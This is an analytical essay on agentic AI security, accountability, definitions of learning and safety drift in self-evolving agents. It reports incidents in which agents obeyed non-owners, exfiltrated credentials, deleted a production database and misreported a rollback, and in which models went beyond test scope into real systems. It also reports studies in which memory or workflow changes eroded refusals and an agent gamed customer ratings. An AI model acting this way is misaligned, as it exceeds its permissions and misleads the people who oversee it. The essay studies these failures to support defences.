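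The agents that followed a non-owner's instructions are real examples of the confused deputy problem, and no credentials were stolen. The false reports are just as troubling for anyone who supervises agents by reading their messages. Replit's agent made a similar error about the rollback. The agencies advise operators to compare an agent's reports with independent system logs, and these cases support that advice.

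The study shows that such failures can happen but not how often, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and needed only one success to establish each. They also report five failed attempts. For example, agents refused to help with forged email and rejected an attempt at manipulation. Because the command line was unrestricted, the results can't show how the same models would behave with narrow privileges. The test was still fair, since OpenClaw on a personal computer has default access to all the files and accounts on the machine, which is more than these agents had.

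The agents were also less autonomous than the list of failures suggests. OpenClaw can schedule tasks and wake an agent every 30 minutes to look for work. The agents rarely used these features to pursue a goal independently, and usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act alone. Software bugs may explain part of this, but the pattern continued after an upgrade. People prompted most of the agents' actions, and in several of the worst cases the person was someone the agent should not have obeyed. An agent can therefore be dangerous with little autonomy from human direction, since it may be enough that it follows anyone who gives it directions.

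### Remedies and their limits

People who work with agents mostly agree that they should start from established security practices. Riggs and colleagues also found wide agreement among respondents to NIST's request that security concerns are holding back the adoption of agents. Respondents wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

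The oldest established practice is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want this applied continuously. A central service should check each request when the agent makes it, credentials for powerful actions should be issued only when needed and expire afterwards, and agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

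Least privilege is hard to reconcile with the agencies' own definition, in which agents pursue underspecified objectives. Operators can't list the minimum access a job needs if nobody has specified what the job involves. A server-maintenance agent might need one configuration file tonight and a different one tomorrow. Operators can partly address this by giving an agent broad read access but limiting what it can change. Lehrburger and He's agent could query many metrics and logs but edit files in only one directory. Broad read access is still risky if the agent can also send what it reads to someone else.

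The agencies also recommend giving each agent a separate, verifiable identity, with its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a registry. An operator can then see which agent did what and revoke one agent's access without affecting the others. In the procurement scenario, however, the fraudulent payments looked normal because the agent's identity was trusted, so a useful log has to record the requester as well as the agent. The agencies partly address this by asking for recorded chains of delegation with expiry dates.

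One proposal would require a person to approve consequential actions, such as system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records, before the agent proceeds. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that misjudges a deletion as routine would also misjudge whether to ask about it.

Human approval can fail as a safeguard because experienced users often switch to automatic approval, and a person who does read the request may have been deceived. InfoQ (2026) describes a controlled exercise in which a phishing attack led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to collect cloud credentials and send them outside the company. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Asking for confirmation would have achieved little, since the employee had given the instruction. Restrictions on files and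 outgoing connections would have blocked the transfer regardless of who seemed to have authorised it.

Rollback is the only one of these remedies that works after the damage is done. The agencies advise organisations to prioritise reversibility over efficiency and to keep agents away from the logs that record their actions. Backups need the same protection, because an agent that can delete both a database and its copies could make rollback impossible. But restoring data does not make up for the hours customers lost, and many actions outside the operator's systems can't be reversed.

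The table estimates what each remedy could have done in five cases.

| Case | Narrower privileges | Approval by a person | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement scenario | Would limit the loss | Would help if the approver checked who had asked | Contracts yes, payments perhaps not |
| Replit database | Would have prevented the deletion | Would probably have prevented it | Restored the data |
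| Kiro outage | Would have prevented it, by Amazon's account | Might have prevented it | Could not undo the lost hours |
| False police tip | Only by blocking forms | Would probably have prevented it | No use once the tip was sent |
| Credentials exercise | Would block the transfer | Only if someone else had to approve | No use, though the owner could replace the credentials |

### Harm within the permissions

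Narrower privileges do well in the table, which might suggest that access rules are sufficient. An agent can affect the world only through actions the surrounding systems allow, so it can do no harm if those systems block every harmful action.

The argument is valid but depends on the assumption that someone can separate harmful actions from useful ones in advance. The same action is often useful or harmful depending on the circumstances. Restarting a server fixes some faults and worsens others. An agent that manages updates needs permission to postpone them, and the same permission allows it to leave a server exposed for months.

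Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during practice exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A correctly closed network would have prevented all four incidents. In a later test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the testers deliberately provided internet access, and the problem was how the model used it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

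Models in both sets of tests were told to carry out attacks, and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. Anthropic says that the behaviour in the four earlier cases is unlikely in ordinary use, and that the models were always trying to solve their exercises. But when the company edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm.

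A defender of access rules could reply that open internet access was itself too broad a permission. The institute seems to have concluded this, since it no longer allows such access as standard in its cyber tests, and Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it trusts its monitoring. But the same reply could be made after any harm an agent does. The only certain way to avoid it is to grant no permissions, and a maintenance agent that can't restart or edit anything can't make repairs.

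Access rules limit the harm an agent can do. Within that limit, the outcome depends on how well the model infers what people want and whether anyone notices its mistakes. The six agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to combine access rules with testing, monitoring and gradual deployment.

### Who answers for the harm

The agencies tell organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk, but do not say who that should be. Shapira and colleagues' terms help because they separate the provider, who supplies the model, from the owner and the non-owner. If a non-owner persuades an agent to reveal its owner's emails, all three have contributed, and no one of them could have prevented what another did. The non-owner asked for the emails, the owner gave the agent access to them, and the provider trained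 a model that didn't distinguish the owner from the non-owner.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant in a civil lawsuit who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a claim by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Courts don't need to decide whether "autonomously" means without an operator, beyond what the designer built in, or in pursuit of the system's own goals, because the law bars the defence under all three meanings. A company also gains nothing by arguing that its product isn't an agent, since the law covers AI systems generally.

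AB 316 does not make anyone liable by itself. Suppose a hosting company's maintenance agent deletes a customer's data, and the customer sues both the company and the model's developer. The customer still has to prove, for example, that the company was negligent in letting the agent delete live data without approval. The law expressly allows the company to argue that it did not cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the developer should bear part of the blame.

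The law forbids the argument that an agent acted by itself, but it may allow the argument that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. The two are similar, and courts will have to distinguish them. The foreseeability argument is also getting weaker. After the Replit deletion, a company can hardly call it unforeseeable that a coding agent with access to a live database might wipe it, and a customer's lawyer could cite official guidance that tells organisations to expect unexpected behaviour.

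AB 316 bars a defence that might have appealed to juries, though it arguably would rarely have succeeded, since an AI system is not a legal person that could take the blame in its owner's place. In the bank-hacking experiments by Carro and Lagnado, participants rated blame on a scale of 100. When the AI system had chosen the crime, they gave it 74 and the user 50. When the user had ordered the crime, they gave the AI 47 and the user 87. When the story also included the developer, participants saw the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause. The experiments used short stories about deliberate crimes, whereas a jury would hear far more evidence about something more like an accident. Still, the results suggest that a company could have gained some sympathy by emphasising how independently its agent had acted.

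Liability rules do not help people who never learn that an agent was involved. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which occurred in January 2026 and which it identified only in August. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no further cases as serious. Few operators keep records on that scale or can search them, and people outside Anthropic could not have searched its transcripts.

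## Definitions based on learning and adaptation

The server-maintenance agent with fixed weights is a clear case of agentic AI for NIST and the six cyber agencies. It may not qualify under a *learning-centred* definition, under which learning or adapting from experience is a mark of agentic AI. Whether it does depends largely on what counts as learning. People use the word for changes in a model's weights, for notes that an agent keeps, and sometimes just for trying again after an error.

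### Definitions that require learning

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, treat a system as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and give three conditions for being an agent:

- *Interactivity*: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- *Autonomy*: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: it can change the "transition rules" by which its state changes.

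Autonomy in this sense is a weak requirement. A clock that moves its own hands meets it, even though the maker determined every movement. Adaptability is the condition that involves learning.

Whether a system meets these conditions depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the *level of abstraction*, the set of features someone chooses to observe. Suppose the server agent with persistent memory repairs an outage on Monday, writes down what worked, and responds differently to the same alert on Friday. An engineer who sees only alerts and repairs will conclude that the agent's rules have changed. A programmer who can also see the notes might describe one unchanging rule that takes both the alert and the notes as inputs. Floridi and Sanders partly address this by counting a system as adaptable if it stores its rules as part of its state, the observer can see them there, and it meets the other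 two conditions. But someone still has to decide which notes are rules (probably "Check the connection pool first") and which are data (probably last week's error rate).

The government of New South Wales, an Australian state, sets a much looser requirement for learning. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) defines an AI agent as software that works out which tasks a goal requires, decides what to do, does it and "adapts continuously through learning". The guidance states that its definitions are not technical descriptions, and it applies this one inconsistently, since it also mentions simple agents that just follow rules. In its comparison of products, people have to update scripts by hand, and a chat assistant stays the same until someone tunes it. An autonomous agent plans afresh on each run and stores "new facts and strategies", so by this description an agent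 only needs to keep useful notes to count as learning.

According to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*, Australia's federal guidance requires an agentic system to maintain an internal state but does not mention learning. The two governments could therefore classify the same agent differently.

Academic surveys also differ on how central learning is to agentic AI. Sapkota and colleagues, whom Ranisch and Salloch quote, include persistent memory and cooperation between several agents in their definition. They say that memory and reflection let agents "evaluate past decisions, and iteratively refine their strategies". Donta, Saleh and colleagues write in the introduction to *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026) that agentic AI learns and adapts, but in their formal definition they say only that such systems "typically" include learning mechanisms.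 They report that Hosseini and colleagues treat learning as a core property, whereas Schneider and colleagues emphasise reasoning, planning, memory and interaction with the environment.

Company definitions are no more consistent. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares industry definitions on seven features, including learning and memory as separate items, and finds that only autonomy is common to all of them. IBM and Amazon Web Services describe a range from simple reactive agents to ones that update their behaviour based on past actions. They use learning to distinguish types of agent, so a system that doesn't learn can still be an agent.

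### Four kinds of adaptation

These definitions use "learning" and "adapting" for at least four processes, which differ in what changes and how long the change lasts:

- *Responding to feedback within a task*: The agent sees the result of one action and chooses the next accordingly. Google's AI Operator does this when an alert fails to clear after a repair and it investigates again. Nothing has to remain once the task is over.
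- *Persistent memory*: The agent stores text or data and consults it in later tasks. ChatGPT, for example, can save details from one conversation and use them in another.
- *Weight updates after release*: Training continues on data from use, so the model itself changes. In September 2025 the company behind the code editor Cursor described retraining its autocomplete model on whether users accepted its suggestions, and releasing new versions several times a day.
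- *Changes to the agent's own tools or scaffold*: The agent rewrites part of the software or standing instructions around the model. The OpenClaw agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could edit their own operating instructions.

Cursor's autocomplete model suggests code while a person types, so it is closer to the recommender retrained on clicks than to the server agent. In both cases the company runs the training and decides what counts as success.

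The boundaries between the four are not always sharp. An OpenClaw agent's instructions and the server agent's notes are both text in files. The scaffold loads the instructions into every prompt as orders, but it may retrieve a note only when the note seems relevant. If an agent treats its own notes as orders, it has in effect rewritten its instructions.

An observer also can't tell from behaviour alone which process is at work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a language model can respond differently to new instructions or examples while its weights stay the same, so a change in its outputs doesn't show that it has modified itself. If a server agent starts to check the connection pool first, it may have consulted a note, or its developer may have released a new model or edited the prompt. A log of repairs would look the same in all three cases, although the developer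 is responsible for the change only in the last two.

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, divide adaptation differently. Their definition of "functional agency" has three conditions. A system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt its behaviour when that relation changes, so that it performs at least as well as before. They then grade the adaptation:

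- *Contextual* adaptation changes behaviour in response to the situation, such as past interactions. They place language models and driverless cars here.
- *Parametric* adaptation changes the function that connects situations to actions. Their example is a robotic gripper that updates its way of grasping after successes and failures.
- *Reflective* adaptation changes the strategy for learning itself, as when a person gives up trial and error and looks for a rule.

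A thermostat has none of the three, so Miehling and colleagues exclude it. But contextual adaptation covers both a retry within one task and a note that affects behaviour a month later. The server agent would therefore get the same grade with or without memory, although only the version with memory would behave differently because of last month's outage.

### The frozen-weights objection

Osmond and Jego think definitions like the one from New South Wales are based on a myth. They point out that standard agents run on a model whose weights are fixed at release. What policy writers call memory is stored text that the scaffold inserts into the prompt, either automatically or after searching a database. Inserting text doesn't change the weights, so in their view it is not learning "in any machine learning sense".

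Osmond and Jego make the same complaint about the Bank of Singapore, which announced a tool for writing reports on where clients' wealth came from and said the tool would continuously improve through memory and learning. They say that it does nothing until a relationship manager uploads documents, and that what the bank calls learning is retrieval.

They worry about the legal consequences. If a law describes agents as systems that learn, it might require a company to recertify its agent whenever the agent seems to have evolved, "when in reality the system has not changed at all". Regulators might also overlook decisions that developers actually make, such as what to store and what the model should do with it.

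Osmond and Jego are right about how most of these systems work, and they usefully correct the idea that a deployed model is constantly absorbing its users' data. The claim that nothing has changed is harder to accept. Suppose the two server agents have the same model, tools and instructions, and both spend an hour on Monday tracing an outage to an expired certificate. When the same alert appears on Friday, the agent without memory spends another hour on it, while the one with memory finds Monday's note and checks the certificate first. Their weights are identical, so the difference in behaviour must come from the notes the second agent made from experience.

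Elsewhere in the paper, Osmond and Jego criticise regulators for looking at models when they should look at the loop, the tools and the permissions around them. If the agent is the whole arrangement, its stored text is part of it, so an agent with new notes has changed even though its model has not. Their own proposed definition also includes "adapting its behaviour based on human feedback", which makes sense for a frozen model only if adaptation can happen without any change in weights.

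They also call retrieval a deterministic mechanism, but a deterministic program can still learn, because its output may depend on a record that grows with use. Monday's outage can affect Friday's repair even if the scaffold finds the note by a fixed procedure.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) defines adaptation without reference to weights. The system must itself make a substantial share of the decisions that govern its behaviour, be able to revise them when the task or context changes without a person retraining or redeploying it, and adapt to one task without destroying its competence at others. A frozen model with good notes could meet all three conditions, though it could also fail the last if a note about one server led it to misdiagnose another.

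The objection is partly right. A note affects behaviour only if the scaffold retrieves it and the model understands it, and training fixed the model's ability to understand notes. Someone can also read the notes, or delete them to restore the original behaviour, which is much harder with a change spread across billions of weights. These are good reasons to distinguish memory from weight updates, but they don't show that memory isn't learning.

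### Systems that would change their policy

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a formal definition of an agent as a system whose policy, or rule for choosing actions, would change if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would choose another price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

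Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the square it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite one otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The chances of getting the cheese are therefore:

- If the mouse chooses right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
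- If the mouse chooses left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

A mouse that wants cheese goes right. Kenton and colleagues then test for agency in three steps:

1. Change how the world works, for example by moving the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1. The two chances swap.
2. Make sure the mouse can find out, perhaps by letting it repeat the game many times under the new conditions.
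3. See whether its rule for choosing has changed. If it now goes left, it passes.

A further test checks why the rule changed. If the experimenter stops the mouse's choice from affecting where it ends up, an agent should stop responding to the location of the cheese, since no choice can help it. A system that kept changing its behaviour anyway would not be doing so to get the cheese. Similarly, if the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop adjusting to how slippery the ice is, which would show that it valued its position only as a means to the cheese.

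Kenton and colleagues apply their idea to a thermostat by imagining that someone rewires the heater to cool the room. The thermostat still turns the heater on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Similarly, they say that for most systems trained by trial and error, the training process is an agent but the finished policy is not, because it is frozen and won't adapt.

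This seems to distinguish learning from reaction, since the thermostat reacts but fails. The distinction is harder to apply to language models. Suppose a software update reverses a setting on the server, so that raising a number now lowers the limit on connections. The fixed-weight agent raises the number, sees the errors get worse and lowers it again. On a new job a week later, it starts by raising the number again. It changed its behaviour during the first job but kept the same policy for new ones. The twin with memory writes down that the setting is reversed and lowers the number the next time, so its policy has changed.

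But an administrator could also tell the fixed-weight agent about the reversal by adding a sentence to its standing instructions, and the agent would probably then lower the number at once. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because people adapt when someone informs them of a change, and they mention natural language as an easy way to inform them. The same reasoning seems to apply to a model that reads the sentence. Whether the agent's policy has changed depends on whether the instructions are part of that policy or just another observation, to which the agent reacts with its policy unchanged.

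Their method requires someone to make this choice beforehand. It separates ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from "mechanism" variables, such as the mouse's decision rule and the slipperiness of the ice. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent in only one version. The same paper describes the method as theoretical and not usable in practice. The proof that the method identifies agents correctly also assumes that they choose the best available action after every change, which no server agent does.

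Miehling and colleagues base functional agency on Kenton and colleagues' definition, but they accept a frozen language model's contextual adaptation as a modest degree of agency. Kenton and colleagues would require the policy itself to change.

### Plasticity and empowerment in bits

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define *plasticity* as how much an agent's observations influence its actions, and *empowerment* as how much its actions influence its later observations. The idea of empowerment predates the paper by about twenty years. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) explains that the original version applied to an agent that chose a whole series of actions in advance, and that a later version allowed the agent to respond along the way.

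Both quantities use *directed information*, which measures in bits how much one sequence influences another. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For observations *O* and actions *A*, where each observation comes just before the action with the same number, the formula is:

*I*(*O* → *A*) = Σᵢ *I*(*O*₁, …, *O*ᵢ ; *A*ᵢ | *A*₁, …, *A*ᵢ₋₁)

Each term in the sum is the number of bits that the observations so far reveal about action *i*, beyond what the earlier actions already revealed. The two definitions are then:

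- Plasticity of an agent = the maximum of *I*(*O* → *A*) over the environments under consideration.
- Empowerment in an environment = the maximum of *I*(*A* → *O*) over the agents under consideration.

Suppose, for example, that a thermostat's readings are "cold" or "warm" with equal probability, regardless of what came before, and that it turns the heating on exactly when the reading is cold. An observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the action before seeing the reading and none afterwards, so the thermostat's plasticity is 1 bit per reading, or 4 bits over four readings. A faulty thermostat that responds correctly only three-quarters of the time leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty after each reading, so its plasticity is about 0.19 bits per reading. A backup script that copies the same files every night, whatever it finds, has a plasticity of 0.

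The example shows that plasticity does not measure learning. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent has positive plasticity in an environment if and only if its observations influence its actions at some point, so an agent that reacts without learning also qualifies. They tentatively suggest that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. A thermostat in a real room meets that test too, because heating affects later readings and the weather keeps them unpredictable.

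The measure is more flexible than this makes it seem, because Abel and colleagues generalise the formula so that the observations and the actions can come from different periods. One can then ask whether what an agent saw on Monday influenced what it did on Tuesday. Suppose an administrator announces on Monday whether the coming update will reverse the connection setting, with both answers equally likely. Both server agents read the announcement and send the same acknowledgement whatever it says. On Tuesday a fault occurs, and each has to choose its first repair before seeing anything that would reveal the answer:

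- The agent without memory always raises the number. Monday's announcement reveals nothing about its choice, so the influence is 0 bits.
- The agent with memory raises or lowers the number according to the announcement. Its choice is uncertain by 1 bit for anyone who hasn't read the announcement and certain for anyone who has, so the influence is 1 bit.

This calculation distinguishes the twins only because their acknowledgements were identical. If the agents had already changed the setting on Monday to match the announcement, that action would have revealed what they had read. The formula subtracts whatever earlier actions reveal, so it would give 0 bits for both agents on Tuesday, even though only one of them still remembered the announcement.

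An observation can also affect a later action without learning. If a garden sprinkler skips a day after rain, what it detects on Monday determines what it does on Tuesday, but it follows a fixed rule throughout.

Abel and colleagues also mention a variant that comes closer to measuring learning. It measures how much observations influence the agent's *policy*, which it treats as one of a finite set of possible policies. A thermostat has only one policy, so it scores 0 however much the temperature varies. The recommender scores above 0 because clicks change the weights that determine what it shows. For the agent with memory, the score depends on whether its notes count as part of its policy or as observations. Floridi and Sanders have to make the same distinction between rules and states, and Kenton and colleagues between mechanisms and ordinary variables. The mathematics can therefore separate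 learning from reaction only once someone has specified which parts of a system are its rules.

The "mirror" in the title refers to a symmetry between the agent and its environment. An agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, since both measure how much the environment influences what the agent does. If Alice and Bob play two-player poker and each observes the other's moves, Alice's plasticity equals Bob's empowerment.

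Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent can't maximise plasticity and empowerment over the same period. They imagine a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the light changes at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse receives as much new information as possible but controls none of it. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from it. An agent can still alternate between the two conditions, much as the server agent does when it first reads logs that it can't affect and then makes an edit whose effect it can largely predict.

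### The recommender and the two server agents

The table applies only the learning or adaptation part of each account.

| Account | Recommender retrained on clicks | Server agent with fixed weights | Same agent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders's adaptability | Yes | Not between jobs | Yes, if notes count as rules |
| Digital NSW | Yes | No, it stores nothing | Yes |
| Miehling and colleagues | Parametric | Contextual | Contextual |
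| Kenton and colleagues | Yes, counting its retraining | Only if instructions count as policy | Yes, if notes count as policy |
| Abel and colleagues, influence on actions | Above zero | Above zero | Above zero |
| Abel and colleagues, influence on policy | Above zero | Zero, if the policy is the weights and instructions | Above zero, if notes count as policy |

The recommender best meets the learning requirement, yet hardly anyone would call it agentic AI, since it only chooses items for a page. The server agent with fixed weights meets it least, although it is what most engineers now mean by the term. Learning is therefore not enough to make a system agentic, and a definition that requires lasting learning excludes some of the most typical agents. A definition that accepts reaction within a task includes them, but its learning requirement excludes very little, because in almost any agent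 loop the result of each action informs the next.

IBM and Amazon Web Services treat learning as something that some agents do, which is more practical. A company could then say that its server agent acts on infrastructure and keeps notes between jobs, and say separately whether its weights ever change. Requiring learning makes more sense for people who study learning, since they need to group the recommender with the agent that has memory and leave out the agent that doesn't.

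### How much autonomy from the designer

Definitions based on learning presuppose autonomy from the designer, which Russell and Norvig measure by how far a system's own experience determines its behaviour. How much autonomy they presuppose depends on the kind of adaptation. Using feedback within a task requires little of it, and the effects may end with the task. Notes can have lasting effects, but the designer chose what the agent may write down and when it reads its notes. Weight updates can change behaviour in ways that nobody wrote down, although the recommender's makers still chose clicks as its measure of success. An agent that can rewrite its own scaffold may have the most autonomy, because it could change how it records and uses later experience.

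The experience also has to be the system's own. If an engineer writes every entry in the server agent's notes, the agent's behaviour will change from week to week, but the changes will come from the engineer.

Learning and adaptation do not require independence from an operator. Digital NSW adds that agents act "with little or no human input", but that is a separate condition.

Most of these accounts don't require autonomy in goals either. Miehling and colleagues say explicitly that functional agency is autonomy in means, not in ends. Donta and colleagues are an exception. Their definition includes the ability to formulate goals, and one of its underlying principles is "self-governance", which they describe partly as a capacity to adapt objectives in response to feedback. An agent that keeps a server running would meet that description if it learned to pursue something other than uptime,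 but not if it only learned better ways to maintain uptime.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, asks whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. Autonomy alone does not show this, because the designer chose to give the agent the means to rewrite its instructions, even if the designer could not predict what it would write.

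## Safety and regulation of systems that change after deployment

A safety test evaluates a system at one point in time. If the system keeps learning after deployment, people may end up using a version that nobody has tested. Likewise, a designer who lets an agent rewrite its own instructions can no longer rely on tests of the original version.

Suppose a company tests its server-maintenance agent in January, when the agent's file of notes is empty. The agent asks an engineer before every restart, and the company deploys it. By June the agent has written 300 notes, and the model now receives each alert together with whichever notes the scaffold retrieves, which the January test didn't cover. The agent may still ask before every restart, but the company can't know this without testing it again.

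Changes to weights raise the same problem. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a released model collects benchmark reports, security reviews, integration tests and sometimes outside certification, all of which refer to one exact file. Ordinary retraining produces a different file, so the operator has to gather the evidence again, which the paper describes as a greater burden of continual learning than the computing time.

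A system can become unsafe even if it learns only from harmless material. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 683 papers and concludes that legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely, or with more authority, than the original situation justified. For example, a log might record that an engineer once restarted a server without asking anyone. This record is harmless until the agent turns it into a rule that restarts need no approval.

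### What can drift and what people can undo

The four kinds of adaptation leave different traces, so different people are in a position to notice a problem and reverse it.

| Kind of adaptation | What can drift | Who could notice | What people can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback within a task | The plan for the current job | Anyone who reads the log of the run | Nothing remains in the agent, but its actions may have lasting effects |
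| Persistent memory | What the agent treats as true, normal or permitted | The operator, by reading the notes and repeating tests | The notes, though summaries and copies may survive |
| Weight updates | Any behaviour, including refusals | The developer, by testing each version | The whole update, if the developer kept the old weights |
| Changes to tools or scaffold | What the agent can do and which checks it runs | The operator, by comparing versions of the code | The code, but not what it did in the meantime |

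An agent's notes can be harder to remove completely than a weight update. A developer can undo an update by restoring the previous weights, but a bad note may already have spread to a summary, a standing instruction or another agent's memory. Chen and colleagues observe that an attacker needs only one working route, whereas someone repairing an agent has to show that no remaining copy can bring the problem back. They found little research on that kind of repair, or on whether problems return once an agent resumes learning.

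### Experiments on agents that change themselves

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. They looked for it in the model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps that the scaffold runs).

For the model, they tested systems that had trained themselves. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns from its attempts to solve them. Every model they tested became less safe, although the training material contained nothing explicitly harmful. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the model every ten, its safety declined gradually. The Absolute-Zero models started from base models, which usually have had little training in refusing requests, so further training has little of it to undo. But a system built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which had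 received such training, also became less safe.

In the memory experiment, a coding agent with fixed weights worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and wrote down strategies that had helped. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code in a standard test. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%. The share of requests for which it produced the harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and in about a quarter of cases it neither refused nor produced the code. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9%.

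Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds, testing it every ten. Its safety was stable until round 60, then suddenly collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings. In 40 further cases, the researchers wrote the agents' past experiences by hand. On average, models chose the action that had worked before over the customer's or company's interests about 72% of the time, and they never did so without the memories. The 72% isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in a real business, because the handwritten histories contained misleading shortcuts.

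The tool experiments provide weaker evidence about drift. In 25 cases, an agent was first given a harmless job for which it might build a tool, such as unpacking an archive, and then a similar job where a careless tool would be dangerous, such as unpacking an archive designed to overwrite a system file. Eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In another test, agents had to decide whether to adopt 371 samples of software with hidden malicious code. The best model refused only 7.28% of them, and 69% when told to check for danger. Neither test compared an agent before and after a change, so the models may simply have been poor at judging code from the start. Reusing tools still makes this worse, because one flawed tool can affect many later jobs.

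Shao and colleagues let an optimiser rearrange a coding system's workflow over 20 iterations to improve its test scores. The winning workflow made three independent attempts at each problem and combined them into one answer. With this workflow, the system's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed attempt, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one. Restoring the old workflow would be easy, but someone would first have to suspect that the new one had caused the drop in refusals.

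These were research systems, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. Most of the safety tests also used openly malicious requests, which a company's maintenance agent would seldom receive. The refund case is closer to ordinary work because nobody attacked the agent and its customers were pleased.

### Memory that grows without an attacker

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an agent's memory fills with routine work. The study first tested an email agent on 1,867 messages from a mailbox at the energy company Enron. The agent's violations, such as disclosing private information, accumulated over time, but so did those of an agent without memory. The emails were becoming more sensitive as Enron approached collapse, so an operator who only counted incidents could not have told whether memory was to blame.

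They therefore designed a test that keeps the questions constant:

1. Replay the agent's first 200 interactions to build up its memory.
2. Freeze the memory and give the agent 40 fixed requests, without letting it store them.
3. Give the same requests to the same model with no memory.
4. Count a violation only if the agent with memory was unsafe, the one without was safe, and the unsafe content came from memory.
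5. Repeat after 400 interactions, 600 and so on.

They used this test on eight memory designs in a simulated medical practice, a simulated university office and Enron mailboxes. A typical failure would be including one patient's details in a reply to another patient with the same illness. In the simulated offices, designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of roughly 30 to 50%, while a design that favoured recent messages stayed at around 10 to 20%. Shuffling the order of the interactions did not remove the upward trend in violations, so the amount and content of the stored material mattered more than its sequence.

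Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, with four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They planted passwords in the agents' files, gave the agents 20 ordinary developer tasks, and checked whether the passwords appeared in replies, new files or logs. As they added up to 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 words) of unrelated, harmless work to the agents' memory, exposure increased in all seven combinations of model and platform tested, and no agent pointed out the problem.

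The OpenClaw result applies to deployed products better than most, because people use OpenClaw and the experiment used OpenClaw's own memory system. The failure rates are much less certain. With 20 tasks, a rate of 10% means two failures. The main office tests used requests that had already caused problems in a pilot, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues warn against treating the rates as how often failures occur in normal use. A random set of requests gave lower rates but the same upward trend.

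*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of seven models, suggests why experience with harmless tasks can make agents less safe. The agents kept notes only on harmless tasks, and their model weights stayed fixed. With these notes, GPT-4o's failure rate on a set of harmful browser tasks rose from 37% to 51%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 22%. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 38% and 17%, so the longer prompt was not the cause. They conclude that records of completed tasks encourage an agent to complete tasks. Adding records of refusals made agents safer, but also made them refuse harmless requests.

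Al-Tawaha and colleagues blame the OpenClaw failures partly on the sheer volume of text, which they think draws attention away from safety instructions. Zhao and colleagues' control counts against that explanation, though it probably involved far fewer than 20,000 tokens.

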